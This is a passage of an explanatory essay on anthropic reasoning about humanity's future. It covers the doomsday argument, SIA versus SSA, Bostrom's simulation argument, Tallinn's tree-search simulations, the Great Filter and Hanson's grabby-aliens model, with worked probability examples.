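The order in which you learn the two facts makes no difference. Mogensen says that if you discovered your importance before your location, your importance would cancel SIA and your location would then favour an early end. But every pivotal person is also early, so your location adds no evidence once you know you are pivotal. People who are both make up 5 per cent of the smaller total and 0.005 per cent of the larger one. Together the two facts therefore favour an early end by 1,000 to 1, not a million to 1, and SIA cancels all of it.

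The same goes for someone who uses SSA without SIA and has already updated on their birth rank. They are 91 per cent confident of the smaller total, and noticing that they are pivotal should not change that. Treating their pivotal position as separate evidence would wrongly raise their confidence to 99.99 per cent.

Our importance can still be ordinary evidence of early extinction. Suppose people at our stage of history would face a serious danger of extinction in 90 per cent of the histories that end early but only 30 per cent of the long ones. Discovering that we face such a danger would then triple the odds of an early end, raising a probability of 1 per cent to about 3 per cent. Anyone who learned about nuclear weapons would make the same kind of update without anthropic reasoning.

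### Mogensen's ways out

Mogensen considers whether we could be less unusual than his premises imply, in which case our importance would no longer be evidence of early extinction. He doesn't conclude that extinction is near.

Perhaps the danger never passes, and every generation faces a risk of extinction. That would make our generation ordinary, but it would do little to improve humanity's prospects. At a constant risk of 15 per cent per century, the chance of extinction would be more than 50 per cent within 450 years and 99 per cent within 3,000.

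The danger may instead fall for a very long time and then return. The stars will stop shining after about 10^14 years, and many people may be alive at the time. If so, our level of *risk* might be about average. But we would still be unusually important, because by the time the stars die, most of the people who could ever live would already have done so, and fewer future lives would depend on anyone's choices.

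The remaining possibility is that we can't reduce the danger. Attempts to do so may have little effect because they have to work through slow institutions and complicated networks. Mogensen says he doesn't know whether to accept this or the high probability of extinction, but leans towards thinking we have little influence. He is also unsure whether reducing the risk of extinction should remain a high priority if that is right.

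This way out is less effective than it looks. We observe only signs of our importance, such as weapons that could kill most of humanity, and even if we are powerless, few people in a long history may ever see such signs. The table shows the effect of updating under SSA on the fact that we seem pivotal, leaving birth rank aside. The prior probabilities are 5 per cent for an early end, 85 per cent for a long history in which we are pivotal, and 10 per cent for a long history in which we only seem to be.

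| If we are powerless, the share of people in a long history who seem pivotal | Early end | Long history, and we are pivotal | Long history, and we are powerless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% (only people in our era) | 98.1% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 71% | 1% | 28% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.3% | 80% |

Being powerless makes our position ordinary only if many people in other eras also have strong but misleading evidence that they are important. MacAskill suggested that people in one century out of a hundred might have such evidence. At that rate, an early end is still the most probable of the three possibilities. For someone who uses SSA and also takes birth rank into account, being powerless weakens the case for an early end even less, because powerless people who live early are still early.

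### A pivotal century and a vast future

Many people believe both that our century is pivotal and that the future is vast. Longtermists think that the value of our actions depends mainly on their effects in the very long run. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill reported that many of the longtermists he knew would give the hinge claim a probability above 30 per cent, and he found it striking that the two beliefs so often went together. Harris concludes from Mogensen's paper that people who hold both beliefs should either expect extinction or doubt that they can affect its likelihood.

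If the objection about double counting is correct, the two beliefs don't conflict in any new way. Someone who uses SSA with all humans in the reference class already has a reason to doubt that the future will be vast, because they were born early, and being pivotal doesn't add to that reason. Neither fact gives someone who uses SIA a reason to doubt a vast future.

This does not affect MacAskill's own argument, because he asks only how likely a person is to be pivotal if the future is vast. SIA matters when you compare a vast future with a short one, as Mogensen does. So MacAskill, who cites Mogensen's paper on this point, can be right that SIA does not settle his question even if Mogensen is wrong about extinction.

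The Reducing Suffering essay, whose author has since come to doubt SSA, argues that if we accept SSA and count all future people, an attempt to prevent extinction will very probably fail, because success would make us surprisingly early. Suppose a project has, on ordinary evidence, a one in a million chance of turning a history of 200 billion people into one of 200 trillion. It would then add about 200 million lives on average. Under SSA, the chance falls to one in a billion and the average to 200,000 lives. Mogensen measures importance by what a person can expect to achieve, so the people who could carry out this project are about a thousand times less important than they appeared before the update.

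## Simulations as an explanation for living just before the singularity

Shlegeris suggested that anyone who finds our place in history suspicious should ask whether we are where we seem to be. Tallinn had already proposed in 2012 that most people who seem to live just before a singularity are in simulations. He was building on an argument that Bostrom published in 2003.

### Bostrom's three options

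Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, assumes that a computer would be conscious if it reproduced a human brain in enough detail, perhaps down to the individual synapses. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 experts how likely it is that computers could in principle have conscious experiences, and the median answer was 90 per cent. They warn that their sample probably contains too many people who take the idea seriously.

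Bostrom then estimates how much computation it would take to simulate humanity's mental history. A hundred billion people living 50 years each would have about 10^20 seconds of experience in total. At 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second for each brain, simulating all of it would take 10^34 to 10^37 operations. (Bostrom's totals are ten times too low, but this doesn't affect the argument.) A computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10^42 operations per second, so it could simulate all of this experience in about 15 millionths of a second. The simulators could leave out most of the rest of the universe, such as the inside of the Earth, and fill in details only when somebody looked.

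A posthuman civilisation, in Bostrom's sense, has most of the technology that physical laws allow. Let f_P be the fraction of civilisations at our level that become posthuman, f_I the fraction of those that are interested in simulating their ancestors, and N_I the average number of simulations that each interested civilisation runs. The fraction of people with human-type experiences who live in simulations is then:

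f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N_I) / (f_P × f_I × N_I + 1)

The 1 stands for the original history. If one civilisation in a hundred becomes posthuman, one in a hundred of those is interested, and each interested one runs a million simulations, the product is 100 and f_sim is 100/101, or 99 per cent. N_I could be far larger than a million, so f_sim is close to 1 unless f_P or f_I is close to zero. At least one of these must therefore be true:

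1. Almost no civilisation at our level becomes posthuman.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisation is interested in simulating its ancestors.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

Bostrom doesn't claim to know which of the three is true. In 2003 he suggested dividing our confidence roughly evenly among them. Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, cites him as later putting the probability that we are in a simulation at about 20 per cent.

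Even if almost everyone like you is in a simulation, you need a further principle to conclude that you probably are too. Bostrom illustrates it with a stretch of DNA that has no noticeable effects. If 98 per cent of people carry it and you haven't taken a test, you should be 98 per cent confident that you do. He considers this principle a much weaker assumption than the one behind the doomsday argument, because you know which century you live in but not whether you are in a simulation.

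One objection is that you do have evidence about whether you are simulated. Future historians will have no record of the books on your shelf, so probably none of the people they simulate will see exactly those books. But simulated people see particular books too, and nothing about yours suggests that they are real. The DNA example works the same way, since everyone who carries the DNA also has experiences that nobody else has.

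A more technical problem went unnoticed for years. Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011) point out in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument* that the formula can fail if some civilisations have far more people than others. Suppose that one civilisation dies out after 900 billion people, and another becomes posthuman after 100 billion and simulates its own history ten times. The formula puts the share of people who live in simulations at 5/6, or 83 per cent, but a trillion people lived in simulations and a trillion didn't, so the correct figure is 50 per cent. With more extreme numbers, all three of Bostrom's options could be false.

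Bostrom and Kulczycki suggest two ways to repair the argument. The first is to assume that civilisations that run no simulations don't have vastly larger populations than those that do. The second is to count only people at our point in history. They rank everyone in a history by how close their birth was to the creation of the first processor that ran at one megahertz, which in our history was in the 1970s. Any history with computers has exactly one person whose rank is one billion, however many people it contains in total. If most of these histories are simulations, most people with that rank are in simulations.

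### Tallinn's search for other superintelligences

Bostrom's ancestor simulations cover the whole of history up to the posthuman stage. About 7 per cent of the people born so far are alive now, so belonging to the last generations in such a simulation wouldn't be very surprising. Tallinn describes simulations in which a much larger share of people would live near the end.

Tallinn presents the idea as a cartoon about Fred, a programmer who hears on the news that a singularity is coming. The singularity may end with all the matter in the universe arranged for computing, and programmers like Fred may determine whether humans survive it. Fred sets out to find the professor who predicted this and learns the parts of Tallinn's argument from people he meets on the way.

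A pool player tells Fred that a person is an algorithm run by a brain, and that the person would feel the same on other hardware. Scientists then copy Fred and his room overnight and merge the two copies a day later. Fred notices nothing, and Tallinn thinks it would have been meaningless for him to ask which room he was in. A cosmologist adds that the universe may be large enough to contain many copies of everybody. On this view, Fred should expect to have experiences that are common across the universe.

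Tallinn admits that an infinite universe poses a problem for this argument. You could pair every rare experience with a common one without running out of either, so neither kind would be more numerous. He answers that we lose lotteries much more often than we win them, so either the universe is finite or frequency matters even in an infinite one.

He finds it hard to believe that nearly every civilisation dies out early or loses interest in history. Even a superintelligence might have to run simulations to make predictions and plans. It might also want to talk to other superintelligences, but light would seem very slow to something that thinks so fast, and parts of the universe are permanently out of reach. It would be easier to simulate another superintelligence and talk to the simulation. Since it wouldn't know which ones exist, it would have to search through the possible ones by simulating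 the histories that could produce them.

Many of those histories would begin the same way, and simulating the shared part more than once would be wasteful. The superintelligence could run one history up to its singularity, go back one step, change something and run it forward again. Then it could go back two steps and do the same. This method, which programmers call a tree search, runs early history once, as the trunk, and the years just before the singularity a huge number of times, as the branches. Most simulated people who live before the singularity therefore live just before it.

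Other kinds of simulation could have a similar effect. In *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019) imagine people in the twenty-third century running thousands of simulations of the twenty-second. People in each of those simulations then run thousands of simulations of the twenty-first. The process stops with us because we can't yet run such simulations, so our century has the most copies. People might also simulate their options before making an irreversible choice, which Sentience Institute's *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* describes as looking before we leap.

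But simulators could create plenty of minds that aren't like ours. The Sentience Institute report suggests that much of the value of the future may lie in virtual paradises, whose inhabitants would be unlikely to think they were living in 2026. The same problem applies to Tallinn's search for superintelligences to talk to, because the simulators may use far more computing power on conversations after each simulated singularity than on the humans before it. Learning about their origins gives the simulators a reason to simulate us, but it doesn't mean most simulated minds are like ours. If the simulated superintelligences count as observers, living before a singularity could still be very rare.

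### How close to the end we should be

Suppose the number of simulated histories doubles every year until the singularity. If the last year has 1,024 versions, the year before has 512 and the one before that has 256. About half of all simulated years are then last years. If the number doubles every d years, the general formula is:

P(at least t years before the singularity) = 2^(−t/d)

If d is one year, so that the tree doubles every year, the chance of being at least ten years from the end is 1/1,024, or about 0.1 per cent. Hanson's *Em Econ, London Style* (2012) quotes the announcement of a later talk by Tallinn about the coincidence of being born "just decades before" a singularity. In this tree, the chance of being at least three decades from the end is about one in a billion. The people who heard "Why Now?" in 2012 turned out to be at least about 14 years from the end, which had a chance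 of about one in 16,000.

A superintelligence could presumably branch much more often than once a year. If the number of histories doubled every second, half of all simulated time would fall in the last second, so we should expect the singularity at any moment.

| Histories double every | Chance of being at least 10 years from the end | Chance of being at least 1,000 years from the end |
|---|---|---|
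| second | practically zero | practically zero |
| year | 0.1% | 1 in 10^301 |
| 10 years | 50% | 1 in 10^30 |
| 50 years | 87% | 1 in a million |

A tree that doubles every few decades avoids the problem and still explains why we don't live in the Middle Ages. The simulators would also have a reason to branch this slowly. Two histories that separate a second before the singularity will probably produce almost identical superintelligences, so simulating both would tell the simulators very little. They would do better to branch at events that change which superintelligence emerges, and those events might be years or centuries apart. Nobody knows how often such events happen, though, so Tallinn's idea doesn't predict how far from the singularity we should be.

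### Armstrong's five worlds

These calculations use SSA, because they treat your chance of being at a given stage as that stage's share of all simulated years. The mathematician Stuart Armstrong applied SIA to Tallinn's tree. He points out that SIA counts only people who share your evidence, which includes the stage your civilisation has reached.

Armstrong compares five possible worlds. In the one Tallinn describes, the simulations form a tree with eight civilisations at our stage, which is the last before the singularity. In two of the others, the tree has another stage after ours. In the remaining two, the histories are separate and don't branch. The totals in the table assume that each tree starts from one history and doubles at every stage, and that each separate history has four stages. The last two columns start from equal confidence in all five worlds.

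| World | Civilisations at our stage | Total across all stages | Probability under SIA | Probability under SSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, ours is the last stage | 8 | 15 | 25% | 34% |
| Tree with a later stage, as many at our stage | 8 | 31 | 25% | 17% |
| Tree with a later stage, same total | 4 | 15 | 13% | 17% |
| Separate histories, as many at our stage | 8 | 32 | 25% | 16% |
| Separate histories, same total | about 4 | 15 | 12% | 16% |

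Under SIA, Tallinn's world is no more probable than either of the other worlds with eight civilisations at our stage. Favouring it requires a different prior, and Armstrong suggests one that makes a world less probable the more civilisations it contains in total, whatever its shape. This prior makes the worlds with eight civilisations at our stage and a larger total less probable than Tallinn's, and SIA does the same to the worlds with only four at our stage.

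If the prior is inversely proportional to the total, SIA gives exactly the probabilities in the SSA column. Olum could have used this kind of penalty against the presumptuous philosopher, but in both cases it also brings back the doomsday argument. A follower of SIA therefore can't use Tallinn's tree to explain our position without a prior that most followers of SIA would want to avoid.

Armstrong has to rule out some other worlds too. A superintelligence might simulate only the people near a singularity and use statistics to fill in everything earlier. This would explain our position without any tree. SIA would strongly favour this world, and the prior wouldn't count against it because its total population is small. Or a superintelligence might simulate you alone, over and over. Under SIA, only an extremely low prior stops this from becoming the most probable world. Bostrom notes that simulations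 of a single person would have to outnumber complete ancestor simulations by about 100 billion to one before they contained most simulated people.

### Simulations that end early

Being in a simulation might make it ordinary to live just before the singularity, but our future might still be short. Bostrom notes that simulating even one posthuman civilisation could take too much computing power, because the simulators would also have to run every simulation that it ran. In that case they would probably end our simulation when we were about to become posthuman. Turchin and colleagues think this kind of overload is the most likely reason for a simulation to end. They expect most kinds of simulation that we might be in to end within tens to hundreds of years.

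Counting civilisations leads to a similar result, whatever the simulators intend. Suppose a real civilisation runs a thousand simulations, the civilisation in each of them runs another thousand, and the computing power is then used up. Only 1,001 of the 1,001,001 civilisations, or 0.1 per cent, run simulations. If each of those had run only two, the share would be three out of seven. Civilisations that never run simulations may have fewer people, in which case a randomly chosen person is more likely to live in a civilisation that does run them than these shares suggest.

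Turchin and colleagues also quote the philosopher Preston Greene, who argues that if we programmed our simulations to stop before the people in them could start their own, we would have evidence that somebody had programmed ours in the same way. His argument is more persuasive if the simulators are our descendants than if they are aliens, who might reason differently. Turchin and colleagues think aliens are more likely, and that this weakens Bostrom's first option, because aliens could simulate us even if humanity died out. But if humanity was bound to die out, other civilisations probably were too.

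Bostrom says we might hope that we are in a simulation, because this would make it less likely that nearly all civilisations die out. But if simulators don't have enough computing power to let us become posthuman, he thinks our best hope is that posthumans have no interest in simulating their ancestors.

### Putting doomsday and simulation together

Simulations can make an early birth rank less surprising in a long future. In a third history, alongside the earlier ones of 200 billion and 200 trillion humans, 200 trillion humans live and run 1,000 simulations of the first 200 billion. This history contains 400 trillion people, half of them simulated. One person outside the simulations and one in each simulation seem to have your birth rank of 100 billion. That is 1,001 people, or about one in 400 billion, compared with one in 200 billion in the short history and one in 200 trillion in the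 long history without simulations.

| History | Before | SSA, given your apparent rank | SIA, given your apparent rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early extinction | 1% | 18% | 0.01% |
| Long future, no simulations | 90% | 2% | 1% |
| Long future with 1,000 simulations | 9% | 80% | 99% |

Both rules favour the simulations, although they disagree about extinction. The result still depends on the prior. If the long future with simulations has a prior probability of 0.01 per cent instead of 9 per cent, its probability rises only to about 0.5 per cent under SSA and 9 per cent under SIA. Under SSA, the number of simulated people must also grow with the number of posthumans, because a thousand simulations would make our position hardly more typical in a galaxy of a trillion trillion people.

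Aranyosi (2004), in *The Doomsday Simulation Argument*, combines the doomsday and simulation arguments and concludes that humanity will almost certainly become posthuman and that we are almost certainly not in a simulation. On the figures above, this conclusion is improbable under both SSA and SIA. Turchin and colleagues also reject it, but by applying Gott's rule to the age of the simulation we are in. They think such a simulation might begin around 1900 and cover about 150 years.

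However, someone in a simulation doesn't know its age. It might have started in 1900, or yesterday with everyone's memories already in place. A commenter on the LessWrong post *A Resolution to the Doomsday Argument* similarly argues that the simulators may have left out most of the people who seem to have lived before us, so our birth rank in the simulation may differ from our apparent rank in history. Turchin and colleagues reply that a simulation that started yesterday would probably end tomorrow. This follows from Gott's rule, but it doesn't help anyone estimate a date.

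Philosophers disagree about whether the doomsday argument or the simulation argument is better. Lewis (2013), in *The Doomsday Argument and the Simulation Argument*, thinks that the two differ in important ways and that only the simulation argument succeeds. Richmond (2008), in *Apocalypse Now Does The Matrix*, explored how the same style of reasoning could lead from one to the other. He later took the opposite side from Lewis in *Why Doomsday Arguments Are Better than Simulation Arguments*, where he claims that arguments against our being in a simulation can use sounder reference classes and need no principle of indifference. One clear advantage of Lewis's position is that we don't know whether we are in a simulation, whereas we do know roughly when we seem to live, but this helps only once we have some idea how many simulations there are.

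### What we can know about simulators

Our evidence about powerful computers comes from the world we see, so if that world is a simulation, the computers outside it may be nothing like ours. Turchin and colleagues answer this objection with an analogy to dreaming. If an alien who seems to know everything tells you that you are dreaming, you are dreaming either way, because the alien is either real and right or part of your dream. The analogy only partly holds, because our expectations about computers might be wrong for ordinary reasons in a world that isn't a simulation.

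Another objection is that the same reasoning can support stranger conclusions. *Freak Observers and the Simulation Argument* (2013) gives a parallel argument that you are a "freak observer", a mind formed by a random fluctuation of matter. Anyone who finds that conclusion absurd has a reason to distrust the simulation argument too.

Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, offers a new argument that we are much more likely to be in a simulation than not, while accepting that similar arguments favour freak observers. Bostrom's argument is only as strong as your confidence that simulated people outnumber others. Suppose you think there is a 1 per cent chance that simulated people outnumber others by a million to one, and a 99 per cent chance that there are none. Under Bostrom's principle, you should be about 1 per cent confident that you are in a simulation. The Proportionality rule from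 Thomas's earlier work on the doomsday argument compares *expected* numbers instead. For each person outside a simulation, the expected number inside is 0.01 × 1,000,000, or 10,000, so you should be 99.99 per cent confident. Anyone who objected to the presumptuous philosopher will probably also object to drawing such a strong conclusion from a 1 per cent chance.

David Chalmers argues in *Reality+* (2022), and again in *The Simulation Hypothesis* (2024), that the objects around us would still be real if we were in a simulation, that we can't know we aren't in one, and that life in one can be good. If he is right that the objects would be real, a simulated singularity would still transform the world of the people who lived through it. Tallinn's explanation changes only how many people have been in their position.

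Bostrom thinks that if we ever ran our own ancestor simulations, we would have to conclude that we were in one. Thomas argues that running simulations, or discovering that others run them, need not make this more probable. For example, suppose there are a thousand simulated histories for every real one, but simulators end all but one in 10,000 before their inhabitants can run simulations themselves, while every real civilisation reaches that point. The odds that we are in a simulation start at 1,000 to 1. If we then ran our own simulations and the world carried on, the odds would fall to 1 to 10.

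## What many civilisations at our stage would imply

A civilisation that could simulate its ancestors could presumably also spread to other stars, yet astronomers have found no sign that anyone has. *The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998) treats this absence as evidence about our own future. Life on Earth has moved into every niche it could reach, and a few willing colonists are enough to start a wave of settlement, even if everyone else stays home. Hanson gives our descendants a better than one in a thousand chance of starting such a wave within a million years. If anyone nearby had done so before us, we would expect to see dismantled planets or stars surrounded by solar collectors, but ordinary physics explains everything we see.

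Hanson lists nine steps on the way to visible expansion, including the first self-reproducing molecules, complex cells, sex, tool use and our present stage. Nothing around the billion trillion stars in our observable past seems to have completed them all, so at least one must be extremely improbable. The Great Filter is whatever makes the whole sequence so improbable. If it lies behind us, for example in the origin of the first cell, we may have a long future. Hanson (1996), in a mailing-list message titled *Re: The Great Filter*, puts our chance of expanding at about one in 10^20 if the whole filter lies ahead. Finding fossils of life that arose independently on Mars would be bad news, because it would suggest that the early steps are easy and leave more of the filter for later.

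We can't tell from an empty sky where the filter is, though. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* cites work by Sandberg and colleagues suggesting that scientists' estimates of how often life begins span more than 200 orders of magnitude. That range leaves so much room for an early filter that the empty sky can't be strong evidence for a late one unless we add an anthropic rule.

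### Why SIA puts the filter ahead

Katja Grace argues in *SIA Doomsday: The Filter Is Ahead* that most civilisations at our stage fail before they expand visibly. The self-indication assumption (SIA) favours worlds with many civilisations at our stage, but we see no sign of other civilisations, which rules out worlds where many of them expand visibly.

Suppose there are two possible worlds. In the first, one planet in a billion reaches our stage, and all of those expand. In the second, one in a thousand reaches it, but only one in a million of those expands.

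| | Early filter | Late filter |
|---|---|---|
| Civilisations at our stage, per trillion planets | 1,000 | 1 billion |
| Share of those that expand | all | one in a million |
| Expanding civilisations, per trillion planets | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Probability before SIA | 50% | 50% |
| Probability under SIA | one in a million | 99.9999% |

Both worlds contain the same number of expanding civilisations, so we are equally likely to see no sign of other civilisations in either. But the second has a million times as many civilisations at our stage, so SIA multiplies its odds relative to the first by a million. This lowers our chance of expanding from about 50 per cent to about two in a million.

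Grace's example has three planets and three stages of life, and one planet always reaches the last stage. If the filter stops the other two before the first stage, the planets pass through three stages in total. If it stops them after the first stage, the total is five, and if it stops them after the second, it is seven. SIA therefore weights these three possible worlds 3 to 5 to 7. You then learn that you are at the middle stage. One planet reaches that stage in each of the first two worlds and all three reach it in the third, so the odds become 1 to 1 to 3.

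*SIA and the Two Dimensional Doomsday Argument* explains why SIA cancels the ordinary doomsday argument but not this one. Moving the filter changes how many civilisations reach our stage, so the number of people in your position is no longer fixed at one.

SSA also favours the late filter in this example. Suppose each civilisation has 200 billion people if it stays at home and 200 trillion if it expands. In the early-filter world, only 0.1 per cent of people live before their civilisation expands or dies out. In the late-filter world, 99.9 per cent do, so finding yourself among them favours that world by about 1,000 to 1. FIC gives the same factor if you count everyone. Grace's thesis compares three anthropic principles. According to its abstract, quoted in *Katja Grace waxes Meteuphoric* (2015), all three raise the estimated risk of extinction, although SSA gives different results under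 some assumptions.

Hanson reported Grace's result in a post called *Very Bad News*. But anyone who thinks Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher should wait for the experiment should also wait for evidence about how easily life begins.

Simulations can weaken the argument for a late filter even for people who accept SIA. Suppose every expanding civilisation simulates a trillion civilisations at our stage. Each world then has 10^15 simulated civilisations per trillion planets, so the extra billion unsimulated ones in the late-filter world lead SIA to favour that world by only one part in a million. SIA also makes it almost certain that we are simulated. If each expanding civilisation ran only 1,000 simulations, SIA would still favour the late filter by 1,000 to 1. A commenter on *Replicating and Extending the Grabby Aliens Model* calls Grace's argument self-undermining for similar reasons. Even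 with a trillion simulations each, the original million-to-one odds return if you assume that you are *not* in a simulation.

### Universal doomsday

The birth-rank argument also changes if there are many civilisations. In *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin start from the theory that the early universe expanded extremely fast. They argue that this makes the universe infinite, while quantum mechanics allows only finitely many histories in any finite region. Every possible history therefore happens infinitely often, with a frequency equal to its probability. Some civilisations exactly like ours die out early and others fill their galaxies.

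As with the thousand planets in Bostrom's example, your birth rank then gives you no reason to think that *your* civilisation is one of the short-lived ones. But it still tells you something about how common they are. Let f be the fraction of civilisations that become long-lived, and let R be the number of people in a long-lived civilisation divided by the number in a short-lived one. The probability of being as early as we are is:

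P(early given f) = 1 / [1 + f × (R − 1)]

If R is 1,000, this is about 9 per cent when one civilisation in a hundred is long-lived, and 0.2 per cent when half are. Someone who began equally confident in these two fractions would end up 98 per cent confident in the lower one. Their estimate of our chance of a long future would fall from about 26 per cent to 2 per cent.

Knobe and colleagues conclude that the doomsday argument applies only to dangers that change the average lifetime of all civilisations. An asteroid on course for Earth is not such a danger, so our early birth ranks don't make a collision any more likely. The argument would apply to a technology that nearly every civilisation invents and few survive.

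*The Doomsday Argument in Many Worlds* (2012) objects to how the update is set up. It argues that we should apply Bayes' rule to theories about how common short-lived civilisations are, not to the frequency itself, because the frequency is a fact about the universe and not a degree of belief. With this correction, the paper accepts the conclusion.

Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013), in *Universal Doomsday*, use this form and show how much the result depends on the prior. If every value of f from 0 to 1 is equally probable beforehand, then:

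P(our civilisation is long-lived) = 1/ln R − 1/(R − 1)

If R is one million, this is about 7 per cent. The ordinary doomsday argument, starting from the same 50 per cent, would leave a chance of one in a million. The outlook is worse if civilisations face several independent dangers and you know equally little about how many survive each one.

| Number of dangers | Chance of a long future, ignoring that we are early | Chance given that we are early (R = 1 million) |
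|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 7% |
| 2 | 25% | 1% |
| 5 | 3% | 0.02% |

Gerig and colleagues also consider an unknown number of dangers, each of which half of civilisations survive. They try two priors, each of which gives about a 40 per cent chance of a long future at first. (The paper reports about 80 per cent, but its formulas give half that.) Under the first prior, the probability of facing many dangers falls as steeply as the tail of a bell curve, and the chance of a long future drops to 2 per cent. Under the second, each number of dangers is three-quarters as probable as the number before it, and the chance drops to four in a million if R is a billion.

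The difference comes from possibilities that seemed too remote to matter. For example, you might think the chance that as few as one civilisation in a billion becomes large is only one in a million. If R is well above a billion, even that small chance is enough to keep our own chance of a long future at or below about one in a thousand.

Gerig and colleagues acknowledge that SIA cancels this argument too, and disagree among themselves about whether to accept SIA. Someone who accepts SIA would still have to answer Grace's argument, which uses the absence of visible alien civilisations as well as our place in history.

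### What could stop nearly everyone

Neither argument identifies the danger. Olum, in *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation*, calculates that we can be typical people only if fewer than about one civilisation in a billion becomes large. He can think of many ways a civilisation might fail to become large, including nuclear war and a decision not to grow, but finds it hard to imagine them stopping all but one in a billion. The doomsday argument would imply that something must stop the rest.

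Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, suggests falling birth rates as a filter. He projects that if women eventually average 1.35 children each, the human population will drop to about 10,000 by the year 3000. He expects contraception and prosperity to have the same effect on other intelligent species. But a filter has to work almost without exception, and any group that kept having large families would make up a growing share of the population.

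Explanations of this kind also require that a civilisation's machines don't go on to settle the galaxy after it dies out, because we should be able to see them if they did. Dougan argues that machines will never become conscious and will stop working once their makers are gone, but he doesn't show why a machine would need to be conscious to build copies of itself. AI that destroyed humanity and then expanded would be a disaster for us but couldn't be the Great Filter, because it should be visible too.

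### Simpson's urns

In *Apocalypse Now?*, Simpson (2016) claims that the doomsday argument works even under SIA. He treats each civilisation as an urn and its members as balls numbered in order of birth. Suppose you draw a ball from a mixed pile of 20 and it has the number 3. The pile might have come from five urns of four balls each, or from one urn of 20. Five balls have the number 3 in the first case and only one does in the second, so the draw favours the smaller urns by 5 to 1.

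The total is 20 in both cases, and Simpson shows that the result is the same for any total. He concludes that a preference for universes with more observers doesn't affect how many people you should expect in your own civilisation. His forecast matches the one from SSA with a prior proportional to 1/N. At 140 million births a year, that means an even chance of extinction within about 700 years. Allowing for uncertainty about past births, he gives a 13 per cent chance of extinction before 2100, or roughly 0.2 per cent a year.

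However, this assumes that the total number of observers is unrelated to the size of civilisations, so if civilisations are a thousand times smaller, there must be a thousand times as many of them. A more natural assumption is that the number of planets where intelligence evolves does not depend on how long it later survives. If there are a thousand civilisations either way, SIA cancels the doomsday argument as before. Simpson's assumption about the number of civilisations already includes the doomsday argument's preference for small ones.

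He also suggests that small populations may explain the silence. Most people belong to unusually large groups. The median country by population is Slovakia, with 5.4 million people, but the median person lives in a country the size of Pakistan, with 192 million. If civilisations vary as much in size, ours is probably far larger than most. In his three models, the median civilisation has fewer than a million people, which he thinks is too few for an extensive space programme. Small populations could be part of the filter, but at least one civilisation in a million would still be as large as ours, and a small population might grow.

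### A deadline for civilisations like ours

Simpson adds that we could never have found that a machine had used up the Earth's resources in the distant past, because it would have prevented us from evolving. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) applies a similar selection effect to the whole universe.

Their model assumes that life had to complete several "hard steps", each of which would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. Hanson's 1998 paper illustrates this with someone who has one hour to pick five locks, which take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. In the rare cases where she opens all five in time, the first two take about as long as usual, but the last three take only about 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours. In these cases the hard locks open at roughly even intervals, so the time each one took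 is a poor guide to its difficulty.

The chance of completing n hard steps within a time T is proportional to T^n. Hanson and colleagues estimate n from the Earth's history. If n steps occur within a window of about 5.4 billion years, the gaps between steps and the time left after the last one should each average 5.4/(n + 1) billion years. Life appeared after about 0.4 billion years, which suggests 12.5 steps. The Earth has about 1.1 billion years left for complex life, which suggests 3.9. They use a middle value of 6 and consider anything from 3 to 12 plausible.

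If a civilisation requires six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is about a million times as likely to produce one. Some small stars will last roughly two thousand times as long as the Sun. Hanson and colleagues find that over 99 per cent of advanced life should appear after today, and they ask why we are so early. Their finding holds unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

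"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" proposes a deadline for civilisations like ours to appear. In its model, "grabby" civilisations expand at a steady speed, visibly change the regions they control, and prevent anyone like us from appearing there. Civilisations like ours must therefore arise early, before grabby ones fill the universe, however long the stars last.

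To fit the model, Hanson and colleagues treat our date as typical of when grabby civilisations begin. They estimate how fast these civilisations expand from our not seeing any. Ignoring the expansion of space, a civilisation a billion light years away that spreads at half the speed of light would be visible for a billion years before it reached us. At nine-tenths of the speed of light, it would be visible for only about 110 million years. The absence of visible civilisations therefore suggests that they spread at more than half the speed of light. Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe. They also estimate that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that our descendants could meet one 200 million to 2 billion years from now.

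The model also links our chance of becoming grabby to the number of quiet civilisations. Suppose one in every Q civilisations at our stage becomes grabby. Q must be above about 10,000 for us to expect even one other civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy. If quiet civilisations last a million years, Q must be above 10 million for us to expect one there now, and our own chance of becoming grabby would then be less than one in 10 million. Hanson and colleagues note that SIA favours high values of Q in proportion to their size, which is the same conclusion Grace reached.

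### How secure the deadline is

The puzzle about our date depends on treating us as a random draw from all the civilisations that will ever arise. Civilisations that appear trillions of years from now don't change how many people are in our position today, so under SIA our date may need no explanation.

Even someone who accepts the puzzle might solve it without aliens. Planets around small stars may be poor places for life because flares strip their atmospheres or one side always faces the star. Hanson and colleagues reply that this assumes life must follow a path much like Earth's, and that many of these problems would hardly affect an ocean world. The commenter on *Replicating and Extending the Grabby Aliens Model* adds that planets differ in how fast they supply energy to life, as well as in how long they last. If planets around dim stars supply energy much more slowly, the extra time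 may help life there less than the model implies. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* applies FIC to our position around a Sun-like star and concludes that life around the smallest stars may be uncommon, though it could continue far into the future.

*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that we might not notice an expansion, because the evidence against civilisations that conspicuously use whole galaxies doesn't rule out machines that spread quietly. Hanson and colleagues similarly allow that grabby civilisations might change their regions only subtly. In that case, the civilisations might expand more slowly, and astronomers could look for long circular arcs in the sky where those regions end.

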